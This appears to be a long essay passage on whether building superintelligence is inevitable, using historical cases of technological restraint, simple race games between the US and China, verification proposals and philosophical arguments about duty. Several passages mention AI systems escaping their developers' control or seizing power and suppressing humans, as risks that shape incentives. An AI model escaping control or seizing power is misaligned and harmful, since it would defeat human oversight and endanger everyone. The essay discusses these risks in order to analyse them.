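Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the historian Alex Roland's view that people make a choice when they invent a technology and another when they adopt it, and that in modern times those who want to use a technology can hire others to invent it. This is a fair objection to Dafoe, whose account starts after the technology has appeared. The atomic bomb, for example, exists because a government deliberately paid to develop it.

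Dafoe answers that the two sides are looking at different scales. He imagines scientists who study waves. Some have noticed that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown stones do. Then someone reports that the water is highest whenever the moon is overhead. The other scientists would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can explain how the moon pulls on water. In the same way, comparing whole centuries reveals trends that nobody chose, even though a close study of one invention reveals choices and accidents. Dafoe proposes competition as the cause of those trends.

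Historians have a similar argument about war in early modern Europe. They broadly agree on what changed, such as the growth of armies and the spread of campaigns over larger areas. According to *Guns and Government* (2017), they disagree about why, and technological determinism is one of the two main explanations.

I see no reason to reject Dafoe's answer as an account of how farming or firearms spread, but it leaves open which scale applies to the decision about superintelligence. If two governments and a few companies will make that decision within several years, it is closer to the short-term ripples than to the long-run tide. Dafoe seems to agree. He explained his move to DeepMind by saying that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room.

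### What people have held back from

Much possible technology is never built, which people who think technology can't be stopped tend to forget. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Neglect can also slow a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

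The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) summarizes them, including radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and a bomb that Edward Teller planned with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because people remember the weapons that armies used better than those that never got past planning.

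A long list of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. He says, for example, that the early electric car lost to petrol because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but heavy, weak batteries explain this at least as well. It is also possible to be too strict. In *No True Scotland*, Maas complains that people dismiss historical cases so readily that no evidence could ever count against their view. The useful cases are those where somebody plausibly gave something up by holding back, or where somebody had a motive to cheat.

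| Technology | Who held back | For how long | What broke the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning to produce a baby | Dozens of countries, which passed bans after scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 | Nearly 30 years | Nothing so far. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists |
| Editing genes that a child will pass on | Scientists, and most countries with rules on the subject | About six years after the editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012 | The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced edited twins in 2018 |
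| Biological weapons | The United States from 1969, and members of a treaty in force since 1975 | The treaty still stands | The Soviet Union cheated from the beginning, in secret |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries that started or considered a programme | Over 50 years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left |
| Supersonic airliners | The United States, which cancelled its own in 1971 and banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | About 50 years | President Trump ordered an end to the ban in 2025 |

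Human cloning is the clearest case of successful restraint, and it happened without a binding worldwide treaty. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Grace finds it striking that countries have left cloning and genetic enhancement alone without coordinating, even though enhancement might make them more competitive. But any such advantage would take 20 years to appear, because the children would have to grow up first, and few governments plan that far ahead. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether countries would hold back from a technology that might give them an advantage within months.

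He Jiankui broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and nobody rushed to copy him, although by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research the idea again. A norm can survive one rogue scientist when the harm falls on a few children, but a norm against building superintelligence could not be repaired after one rogue project built a system that escaped control.

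The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent. The Soviet Union was one of three sponsors of the treaty banning such weapons, and it expanded its programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and because the treaty had no inspectors, other countries could not check. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans also had a secret programme until he toured their old sites in 1991.

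The Americans really had stopped, and this did them no strategic harm. They had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to what they could already threaten. A country can give up a technology on its own when that technology isn't worth much to it.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. According to Verfassungsblog, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. If those include the programmes of today's nine nuclear states, countries gave up the other 22 to 29. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

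Many of those countries abstained because a stronger one protected or pressured them. American allies in Europe and Asia could do without nuclear weapons partly because they could rely on American ones. No country can offer the United States or China that kind of protection. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that two leading powers could keep everyone else from acquiring a dangerous technology, but poor evidence that they would give it up themselves.

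The United States dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner and let its rivals win. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003 and lost a great deal of public money on it, while the Soviet version carried passengers for less than a year. The United States lost nothing by dropping out, because supersonic airliners were worth less than they had seemed.

### Which features carry over to AI

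The most encouraging feature is the small number of actors, since only two countries and a few companies are at the front of AI. Suppose that each country able to build a technology has a 5% chance of breaking a ban on it in any decade. With 30 such countries, the chance that all of them keep the ban for a decade is about 21%. With two, it is about 90%.

Whether rivals can hold back from AI depends on its cost, which is high now but falling. Dafoe points out that the basic ideas behind neural networks existed for decades before computing became cheap enough to use them, and that any doctoral student could then experiment with them. He concludes that a breakthrough tends to come within a certain period, regardless of who makes it.

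High cost doesn't discourage AI companies the way it discouraged aircraft makers, either. Congress saved money when it cancelled its airliner, but a company that stops improving its model loses customers to competitors. Maas notes that past cases of unilateral restraint often involved technologies that would take a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. Restraint was also easier when a single institution owned the technology or the public found it repellent. These conditions seem weak or absent in AI.

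AI development is also only partly visible to outsiders. A data centre big enough to train a leading model is about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant, but someone who can see the building doesn't know whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training its successor. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, posed a similar problem because it also made medicines.

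AI's military value is the most discouraging feature for anyone hoping that rivals will hold back. Cloned babies have no military value, and biological weapons offered the Americans little they didn't already have. AI already finds security holes that attackers can use. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

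On the ordinary features, AI looks harder to restrain than anything in the table except perhaps nuclear weapons, which the great powers kept. But the builders of a superintelligence might lose control of it and suffer along with their rivals, a risk that is mostly absent from the other technologies. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was a small example of such a loss of control. How much this risk changes the builders' incentives depends on how likely they think it is.

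### A race between two rivals

Grace compares three simple games. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other does. In the second game, building would certainly destroy everyone, so neither side has any reason to build, even though the other could. In the third, building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone, and each side does best by copying the other.

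A version with slightly different numbers shows where the changes occur. Two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence. If both refrain, each gets 3. If anyone builds, there is a probability q that the builder loses control and both get −10. Otherwise, whoever is first gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

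| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 3 | −10q |
| **Build** | 5 − 15q | 2.5 − 12.5q |

If the rival refrains, building is better when 5 − 15q is more than 3, which means q is below 2/15, or about 13%. If the rival builds, building is better whenever q is below 1, because the danger exists either way and refraining only gives up the chance of coming first.

So when q is below 2/15, each side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. At q = 0.1, each gets 1.25 instead of 3. This is the trap that Vinge describes, and goodwill can't get them out of it unless something changes the payoffs.

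When q is above 2/15, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides refrain and one where both build, because neither side gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. At q = 0.3, a side that thinks its rival will build with probability p can expect 3 − 6p from refraining and 0.5 − 1.75p from building, so refraining is better when p is under about 59%.

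| Chance of losing control (q) | Refrain if the rival's chance of building is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never refrain |
| 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 81% |

The payoffs are invented, as Grace says hers are, so the 59% figure doesn't describe Washington or Beijing. The pattern matters more than the figures. Even slight suspicion is enough to start a race when people think the danger is moderate, but they can tolerate much more when they think it is severe.

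Both sides have to believe in the danger for either to hold back. If one government puts the danger at 5%, it will build, and the other will follow even if it puts the danger at 30%. Persuading only the more cautious government therefore won't stop either from building.

Whether a side should race also depends on whether it is ahead. Suppose q is 0.3 and one side would win a race nine times in ten. That side should start building once it thinks there is a 44% chance that its rival will, while the side that is behind should hold off until it thinks the chance is 88%. On these numbers, the leader is harder to keep out of a race. This fits what Trump told reporters in September, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

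The example is too gloomy because it assumes q is the same whether one side builds or both do, although people in a race probably take less care. Suppose a lone builder has a 20% chance of losing control and two racing builders have a 40% chance. Then a side whose rival is building does better to stay out, since it gets −2 that way and −2.5 if it joins the race.

The example also offers only two choices, but a company or country can work on safety and give the results away. Grace tried this in a more detailed model, in which one side puts everything into speed and benefits from half of any safety work the other side does. Even when an unsafe system had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the other side did best by spending all its effort on safety and giving up any chance of coming first, because a rival's victory with some safety was worth more than its own victory with none. This depends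 on the rival using the safety work, and Grace stresses that the answer changes with the numbers. Still, the model shows that a rival's racing does not by itself justify joining the race.

### How believing in the race creates it

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in inevitability creates pressure to get there first. The two-rival example shows when this is true. If q = 0.3 and a government thinks its rival has a 50% chance of building, it should refrain. If its advisers then persuade it that somebody is bound to build superintelligence, and its estimate rises to 65%, it should build, even though nothing about the technology or the rival has changed. The rival, seeing it build, has to build too, so the advisers' prediction comes true.

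Jedlička compares expectations about AI with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because customers believe it is about to fail and take out their money. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes a broader remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. They wrote that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

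Talk of inevitability also affects which policies people consider. In ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits accepts that the argument for keeping up with China and Russia in military AI has real force. But he objects that people who give in to it stop looking for ways to limit such weapons together with their adversaries. If Soviet scientists had known that the Americans had given up germ weapons, some of them might at least have questioned their own work on them.

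But Fisher and Severini's claim holds only if the rivals think the danger is large enough. If q is below 2/15, or about 13%, each side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, so telling them that superintelligence isn't inevitable won't change their decisions. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Somebody who thinks that probably puts q well below 13%. Evidence that AI can escape control would do more to change such a person's mind than reassurance about China.

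Belief in inevitability might also lower people's estimate of the danger, since people tend to view outcomes more favourably when they expect them. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost (2002) gave people different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, and asked how desirable each presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate more favourably when they had read that he was likely to win, even if they opposed him. People without a party showed no such effect, presumably because either result would have disappointed them less.

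Kristin Laurin (2018) found that people adjust their views to a change more once it has happened. People's opinions of San Francisco's restriction on the sale of plastic water bottles were better just after it took effect than just before. After Ontario banned smoking on restaurant patios and in parks, smokers remembered smoking less in those places than they had reported earlier. Americans' views of Trump also improved after his inauguration in 2017. In all three cases, people had known for some time what was coming.

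These results suggest that somebody who believes superintelligence is certain may come to think it less bad. In the two-rival example, a drop in q from 15% to 12% is enough to make building the better move in every case. But the studies found shifts in attitudes toward candidates and water bottles, and Laurin's findings suggest that certainty alone explains only part of the effect. Some people react the other way, resisting something because they feel that others are forcing it on them. Psychologists call this reactance, and Jedlička expects it to be one of the things that could keep AI from developing smoothly.

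### Checking on each other

Suspicion does less harm when each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose that both rivals are refraining, and that each would start building if it caught the other, early enough to have an even chance of coming first. A cheat who is caught then gets 2.5 − 12.5q, which is less than the 3 it would get if both kept refraining. At q = 0.1, where both sides would otherwise race, a 23% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating worse than refraining. If there were no danger, that chance would have to exceed 80%. So even imperfect verification can hold back rivals who fear the technology only a little.

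The hard part of inspection is finding a secret project early enough for the other side to respond. Finding it a month before it succeeds would be too late.

Countries that deeply distrusted each other have let inspectors in before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah, until 2001. This would be harder with a trained AI model, which fits on a few disks, whereas missiles are large. For AI, inspectors would more likely count advanced chips, monitor data centres' electricity use, and check records of what the chips have been doing. Counting chips misses progress from better algorithms, so a limit set this way would have to tighten each year.

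Researchers from the United States and China have begun to study together how far their governments could check each other's promises about AI. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine this question in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November. They think verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

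The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on very little that would need verifying. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years after Geneva without another official dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one.

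By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes a proposal, made amid accusations of AI theft, for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

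After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this. According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz), China's account referred to keeping AI under human control but not to limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

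None of these agreements slows anybody down. They are more like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how easily they could misread each other. An alert channel could still affect a race, because each report of an AI that escaped its developers would give evidence about q to the people whose estimates of it matter most. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects costly mistakes with military AI to continue until a catastrophic one makes everybody reconsider.

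Grace pointed out in 2022 that if fear of China were all that kept the United States from restraining AI, China would be in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. The reverse is also true, and the country that is ahead has more to offer. It took nearly nine years to get from the hotline to the first agreed limits on the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, in 1972. If AI companies automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, Washington and Beijing would have to make similar progress in a year or two.

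## Whether an obligation to shape it follows

Even if Washington and Beijing can't agree in time and nobody can stop superintelligence, that wouldn't justify ignoring it on the grounds that it will arrive whatever people do. Greek philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything.

### The idle argument

Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BC) applies the argument to a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If he is fated not to recover, a doctor can't help him. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

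The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he still rejected the argument because he thought fate decides many events together with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with his wife. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, the sick man may recover because he calls the doctor, in which case fate decided both. The argument's mistake is in the words "whether or not", which imply that the act makes no difference.

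Chrysippus accepted that some events, which he called "simple", happen regardless of what anyone does. Cicero's example is the death of Socrates on a particular day. In *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, O'Keefe (2024) calls this a poor example, since the time of Socrates' death depends on what he does. A better example is that Socrates would die at some time.

Superintelligence can't be inevitable in this simple sense, because people have to build it. If every engineer stopped work and nobody replaced them, it would not arrive. So the claim that it is unstoppable makes sense only if it means that no single person, company or country can stop it, because the others would carry on. That is a forecast of what the others will do, and they could do something else.

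A true forecast doesn't compel anyone to act either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the sceptic Carneades argued that a statement about the future can already be true even if nothing yet in place will cause it to come true. If it is true today that somebody will build superintelligence by 2030, it is true because of what some people are going to do. The forecast's truth doesn't cause their actions, just as an accurate diary entry doesn't cause the events it records.

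Even when people can't prevent an event, they may be able to affect how it happens. A woman who is nine months pregnant will give birth soon whatever anybody decides, but a good midwife can make a great difference to how the birth goes. Cicero reports that Chrysippus compared people to a cylinder that starts moving when somebody pushes it but rolls because of its own shape. Cicero concluded that we can't hinder some effects once their causes are in place, but that in other cases "we have the moulding of their effects in our own power".

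A less encouraging image, which ancient writers also credited to Chrysippus, is a dog tied to a cart. The dog can trot behind the cart or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. The encyclopedia suggests that Chrysippus probably didn't mean that our choices affect only how things happen, since he thought they help to bring about the outcome. If shaping superintelligence were like the dog's choice, it would only make the journey more comfortable. The shaping argument works only if people can change where the cart goes.

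Determinism in the physicist's sense doesn't make it pointless to try to shape superintelligent AI. If earlier causes fix every event, they also fix people's efforts, and those efforts still have results, as a doctor's treatment does. Effort is pointless only where something cancels it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that in some situations the system pushes back against every unit of effort with equal force. He gave the example of the German and Japanese economies, which returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War.

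But both countries emerged with new constitutions and elected governments, and a fairly small number of people, many of them foreign officials, played a large part in that. Economic growth recovered even from bombing, while the change in government has lasted almost eighty years. So people can influence one feature of a society for a short time even when another is nearly impossible to change. The same could be true of AI if competition roughly fixes how fast its abilities grow but leaves open who controls it and how carefully they test it.

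### What "ought implies can" removes

Most philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, holds that a person has a duty to do something only if they have both the ability and the opportunity to do it. A strong swimmer a hundred miles from a drowning child has the ability to save the child but not the opportunity, and so has no duty to.

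If nobody can stop superintelligence, then nobody has a duty to stop it. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a gale is driving a man's boat on to the coast of France. He can't avoid landing there, so he can't sensibly ask himself whether to do it. As long as the rudder works, he can still ask whether to steer for the beach or the rocks, but if the gale is strong enough to fix where he lands, that question disappears too. Similarly, if the way superintelligence arrives were already determined, nobody would have a duty to shape it. People who defend that duty by saying that rivals leave them no choice risk implying that they can't shape superintelligence either.

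Bradley thinks the principle that "ought" implies "can" holds when somebody is deciding what to do, but not when people are describing an ideal, as when a professor says that every student ought to hand in the essay by nine. When people are assigning blame, the principle holds unless the person is to blame for being unable. A swimmer has an excuse for not saving a drowning man if sharks block the way, but a student who went to the cinema instead of writing the essay has no excuse for missing the deadline, even though it is useless to tell him at 8:57 to hand it in.

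Suppose that by 2028 nobody can stop superintelligence, because companies spent the previous two years racing and lobbying against limits. Telling them to stop would then be like telling the student to hand in the essay, but it would still be fair to blame them, because a company can't escape a duty it already has by making itself unable to fulfil it.

The principle also applies only when someone truly can't do something, and people are seldom sure of that. Someone who doesn't know whether he can reach a drowning child should at least try, unless trying is too dangerous. So only someone nearly certain that prevention will fail is free of the duty to prevent superintelligence. Amodei changed his mind about a slowdown within eight months, which suggests that such certainty is hard to justify.

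People can also misuse the principle in the other direction. The legal philosopher Gardner points out that Kant, to whom people often trace it, argued from "ought" to "can", reasoning that because the moral law commands something, we must be able to do it. That may be a good reply to people who say they are too weak to be honest, but it would be a bad argument that two governments can agree on a ban, since agreement depends on more than any one party's will.

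### Why the duty doesn't need certainty

Four numbers determine how much an effort to shape superintelligence is worth:

- *p* is the chance that humans build it.
- *s* is the chance that people acting now can still affect how it arrives, if it does.
- *d* is how much their effort would improve the outcome, as a fraction of what is at stake.
- *V* is what is at stake, the difference between a very good outcome and a very bad one.

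The expected value of the effort is p × s × d × V. Lowering *p*, the probability that humans will build superintelligence, from 1 to 0.2 divides the result by 5. Lowering *s*, the probability that the manner of building it is still open, from 0.5 to 0.01 divides it by 50. Most of the public argument is about *p*, but once *p* is fairly high, *s* matters much more to the duty.

An argument that raises *p* can lower *s*. For example, someone who starts with *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.5 might become convinced that the race is too competitive for anyone to be cautious, and so raise *p* to 1 but lower *s* to 0.1. The product would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, so a stronger belief in an unstoppable race may weaken their duty to shape its result.

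Few people are sure whether superintelligence will arrive within years, much later, or never. The table gives p × s for someone who thinks all three are possible. It assumes that people now have a 50% chance of affecting an early arrival and only a 1% chance of affecting a late one.

| When superintelligence arrives | Chance | Chance that people now can affect how (*s*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
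| Within years | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Much later | 30% | 1% | 0.003 |
| Never | 20% | Does not apply | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.253 |

Someone certain of an early arrival would get 0.5, so someone who thinks it 50% likely has about half as strong a duty. Nearly all of the total comes from the top row. If the same person moved the whole 20% from "never" to "much later", the total would rise by less than 1%. Ord's case for early work on skills and on the direction of the field suggests that people now have more than a 1% chance of affecting a late arrival, but even a 10% chance would raise the total only to 0.28. If their chance of affecting an early arrival were 10% instead of 50%, the total would fall to 0.053.

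These figures for *s* are guesses, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Chalmers used this kind of uncertainty as a reason to start thinking about the problem. In his reply to commentators, he wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Their work might not improve the outcome, but nobody can judge that without a good deal of thought first. He added that this leaves thousands of people to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

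### Why anyone should care

The product measures what an effort would achieve, but a duty also needs a moral reason. Some people base that reason on concern for everyone who might live in the future, others on concern for the people alive now, and others on what anyone owes to those they put at risk.

The appeal to future people comes from longtermism. In its best-known defence, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley support this view in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* by arguing that an enormous number of people could exist in the future and that what happens matters equally whenever it happens.

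The expected number of future people is very large even on modest assumptions. In his *Summary* of the 2021 paper, Thornley supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people, or 10¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill think 10²⁴ is more reasonable, because people might settle space or create conscious machines. Even with 10¹⁴, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

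Thornley gives the example of spending $1 billion on making superintelligence safe, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The table below shows what that buys if the catastrophe would kill everyone, depending on whom one counts. The last row uses Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 per life saved with mosquito nets.

| Use of $1 billion | Who counts | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
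|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of superintelligence | 10¹⁴ future people | 1 billion | $1 |
| Safety of superintelligence | The 8 billion people alive now | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Mosquito nets | People alive now | 250,000 | $4,000 |

If only people alive now count, nets are the better use of the money, although the two would be equal if the $1 billion bought a 1-in-32,000 chance. But a government rarely chooses between AI safety and nets. American regulators usually treat preventing one death as worth more than $10 million, and by that standard the safety work is worth far more than it costs. So the safety of people now alive is enough to justify public spending on this work, and longtermism matters mainly when the work competes with the best charities for money.

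A person's reasons for shaping superintelligent AI depend partly on when they expect it. Someone who expects it in 2028 can act out of worry for their own children, while someone who expects it in 2150 has to care about people who don't exist yet. Those people could be their great-great-grandchildren, so this doesn't require thinking a billion years ahead.

Some people think it is good to make people happy but not to create more happy people, so they may not mind much if future generations never exist. Thornley argues that they still have reason to shape superintelligence, because it could determine whether the people who do live have good lives or terrible ones.

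Longtermism and worry about AI also support each other, so doubt about one weakens the case for the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists, when asked which threats they mean, call AI the leading existential risk this century. If the arguments for that risk are weak, longtermists lose their best example of something worth doing, and working on problems such as poverty and climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

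The duty of people who cause a risk doesn't depend on any such calculation. A factory owner whose plant leaks poison into a river has to stop the leak, even if he gives money to a hospital that saves more lives. Likewise, a company that trains systems able to attack other people's computers owes those people care. A malaria doctor has no such duty because the doctor isn't endangering anybody. This reason is narrower than the other two because it applies mainly to developers and their funders, but it applies to them even if they reject longtermism.

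### Effects that fade or that nobody can foresee

The shaping argument also holds only if the way people create superintelligence makes a lasting difference. Greaves and MacAskill call the opposite view the washing-out hypothesis, the claim that the predictable effects of an action fade so quickly that its near-term effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions, and Thorstad argues that it is true of most.

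Greaves and MacAskill reply that effects last when they help decide which persistent state the world enters. A persistent state is one that tends to continue for a very long time once it begins. Extinction is the clearest example, but superintelligence could produce others. It might seize power and permanently suppress humans, or an authoritarian country that built it first might use it to dominate the world. An action that changes the chance of entering one of these states doesn't wash out, because nothing later undoes it.

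This seems right, but it covers only what happens once superintelligence exists. A safeguard created today has to survive until then. If each year brings a 2% chance that a new government, a new technology or a lost budget undoes it, it has a 96% chance of lasting two years and about a 13% chance of lasting a century. This is one reason to set *s* much lower if superintelligence arrives late. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models the general problem that it is harder to make a predictable difference to more distant times. He concludes that longtermism holds up well if we are willing to act on minuscule chances of astronomical gains, but that otherwise it may depend on plausible but not obvious empirical claims.

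A separate objection is that we are clueless about distant consequences. Delaying a stranger for a minute may change which children she has, and so change history, but nobody can say whether for better or worse. This kind of ignorance matters little, since good and bad surprises are equally likely and cancel out in expectation. Decisions are harder when we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. For example, research that makes a model more obedient may also make it easier to sell, and the revenue would fund a faster AI race.

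This means that *d* in the product might be negative. A project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm is worth only a fifth as much as one that is sure to help. If the chances are 49% and 51%, it is not worth doing. Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of the cluelessness objection and conclude that none defeats their case. They add that anyone who doesn't know what would help can fund research into that question or save the money for later. Neither reply shows that any particular project helps. But some steps are fairly clearly more likely to help than harm. It is hard to describe a realistic way in which letting outside evaluators look for dangerous behaviour makes a catastrophe more likely, though a company might use a good report to justify going faster.

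### Tiny chances of vast value

Many people feel something is wrong with spending $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance when the money would almost certainly save lives elsewhere. They call this fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most pressing objections to their view. The two multiply chances by numbers of people, so the largest possible populations make up most of the expected number. They note that a 50% chance of no future people only halves that number, while a 1% chance of a huge population can multiply it by 100.

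They reply that refusing to be fanatical also has implausible consequences. Suppose you could either save one life for certain or take a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would take the 99% chance. Now suppose you are offered more trades, each of which multiplies the number of people you could save by ten and lowers your chance of saving them by 1% of its current value. After a thousand trades, you have about a 1-in-23,000 chance of saving an astronomical number of people. Anyone who thinks this is absurd has to say which trade went too far, although each one looked as good as the last.

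That makes fanaticism hard to avoid in theory, but people are still uncomfortable with it. Their other reply, that the chances may not be so small, is more useful here. A disaster can be fairly likely even when each contribution to preventing it is small, and shaping superintelligence is such a case for people who think there is a real chance of disaster. If a thousand projects each cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, together they cut it by one percentage point. Voting and paying for one brick in a flood wall are also small contributions to a larger effort, and people don't usually call them fanatical.

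The reply doesn't help people who think the danger itself is remote. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and takes it seriously only because 10²⁴ people might live, relies on the reasoning that the objection attacks. Such a person could reasonably refuse.

According to Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the standard arguments for longtermism support only a minimal version, on which a few neglected risks deserve much more effort than they get. An expansive version would make the far future decisive in nearly every choice, even after society had spent a great deal more on it. The argument that we should shape superintelligent AI needs only the minimal version, so people can accept that argument without basing all their choices on guesses about the far future.

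### Who owes the duty

Thornley explains that Greaves and MacAskill get from what would be best to what people ought to do by assuming that people should choose an action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives, it requires comparatively little sacrifice, and it breaks no serious moral rule. This is close to the step in the shaping argument that people ought to use their influence when the stakes are high and the sacrifice is bearable, but it adds the condition about moral rules. That condition rules out sabotage or lying to the public, however much good somebody expects them to do.

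People's obligations differ because they depend on how much each person would have to give up to help. Most of the world's 8 billion people can do almost nothing about superintelligence, so they have almost no obligation to shape it. A voter can ask a candidate about it, and a journalist can learn enough to report on it well. Few citizens are obliged to change careers.

Governments owe more than individuals do. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. There is good reason to think this holds for AI, because a state can act on a scale where its chances of making a difference are no longer tiny, and it can spread the cost over millions of taxpayers. Only a state can compel a company to allow inspections. A government can't easily plead that it is unable to inspect AI companies,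 because it could have hired inspectors, just as the student could have written the essay.

Developers owe the most, since they have the most influence and create the danger. They also have duties that come with their position. Bradley cites the philosopher Richard Feldman's observation that teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if they are too incompetent to do so. Likewise, a company that can't control the systems it trains still has a duty to control them. The sensible response is to stop it from training such systems until it can, just as an incompetent teacher should lose the class until they improve.

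These duties can conflict with what companies owe their investors, and an individual employee may have little say. A safety team member whose managers ignore every warning has done much of what they can inside the company, but may still have a duty to tell regulators or the public.

### Who may decide

A duty to shape something is different from a right to choose its shape. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that one way to do good is to help decision-makers who understand the stakes, care about safety, and are competent enough to carry out their plans and wise enough to make very hard choices. If a few people in a few companies are going to decide, it is better that they have these qualities. But nobody else chose them, and people who lack wisdom don't usually realize it.

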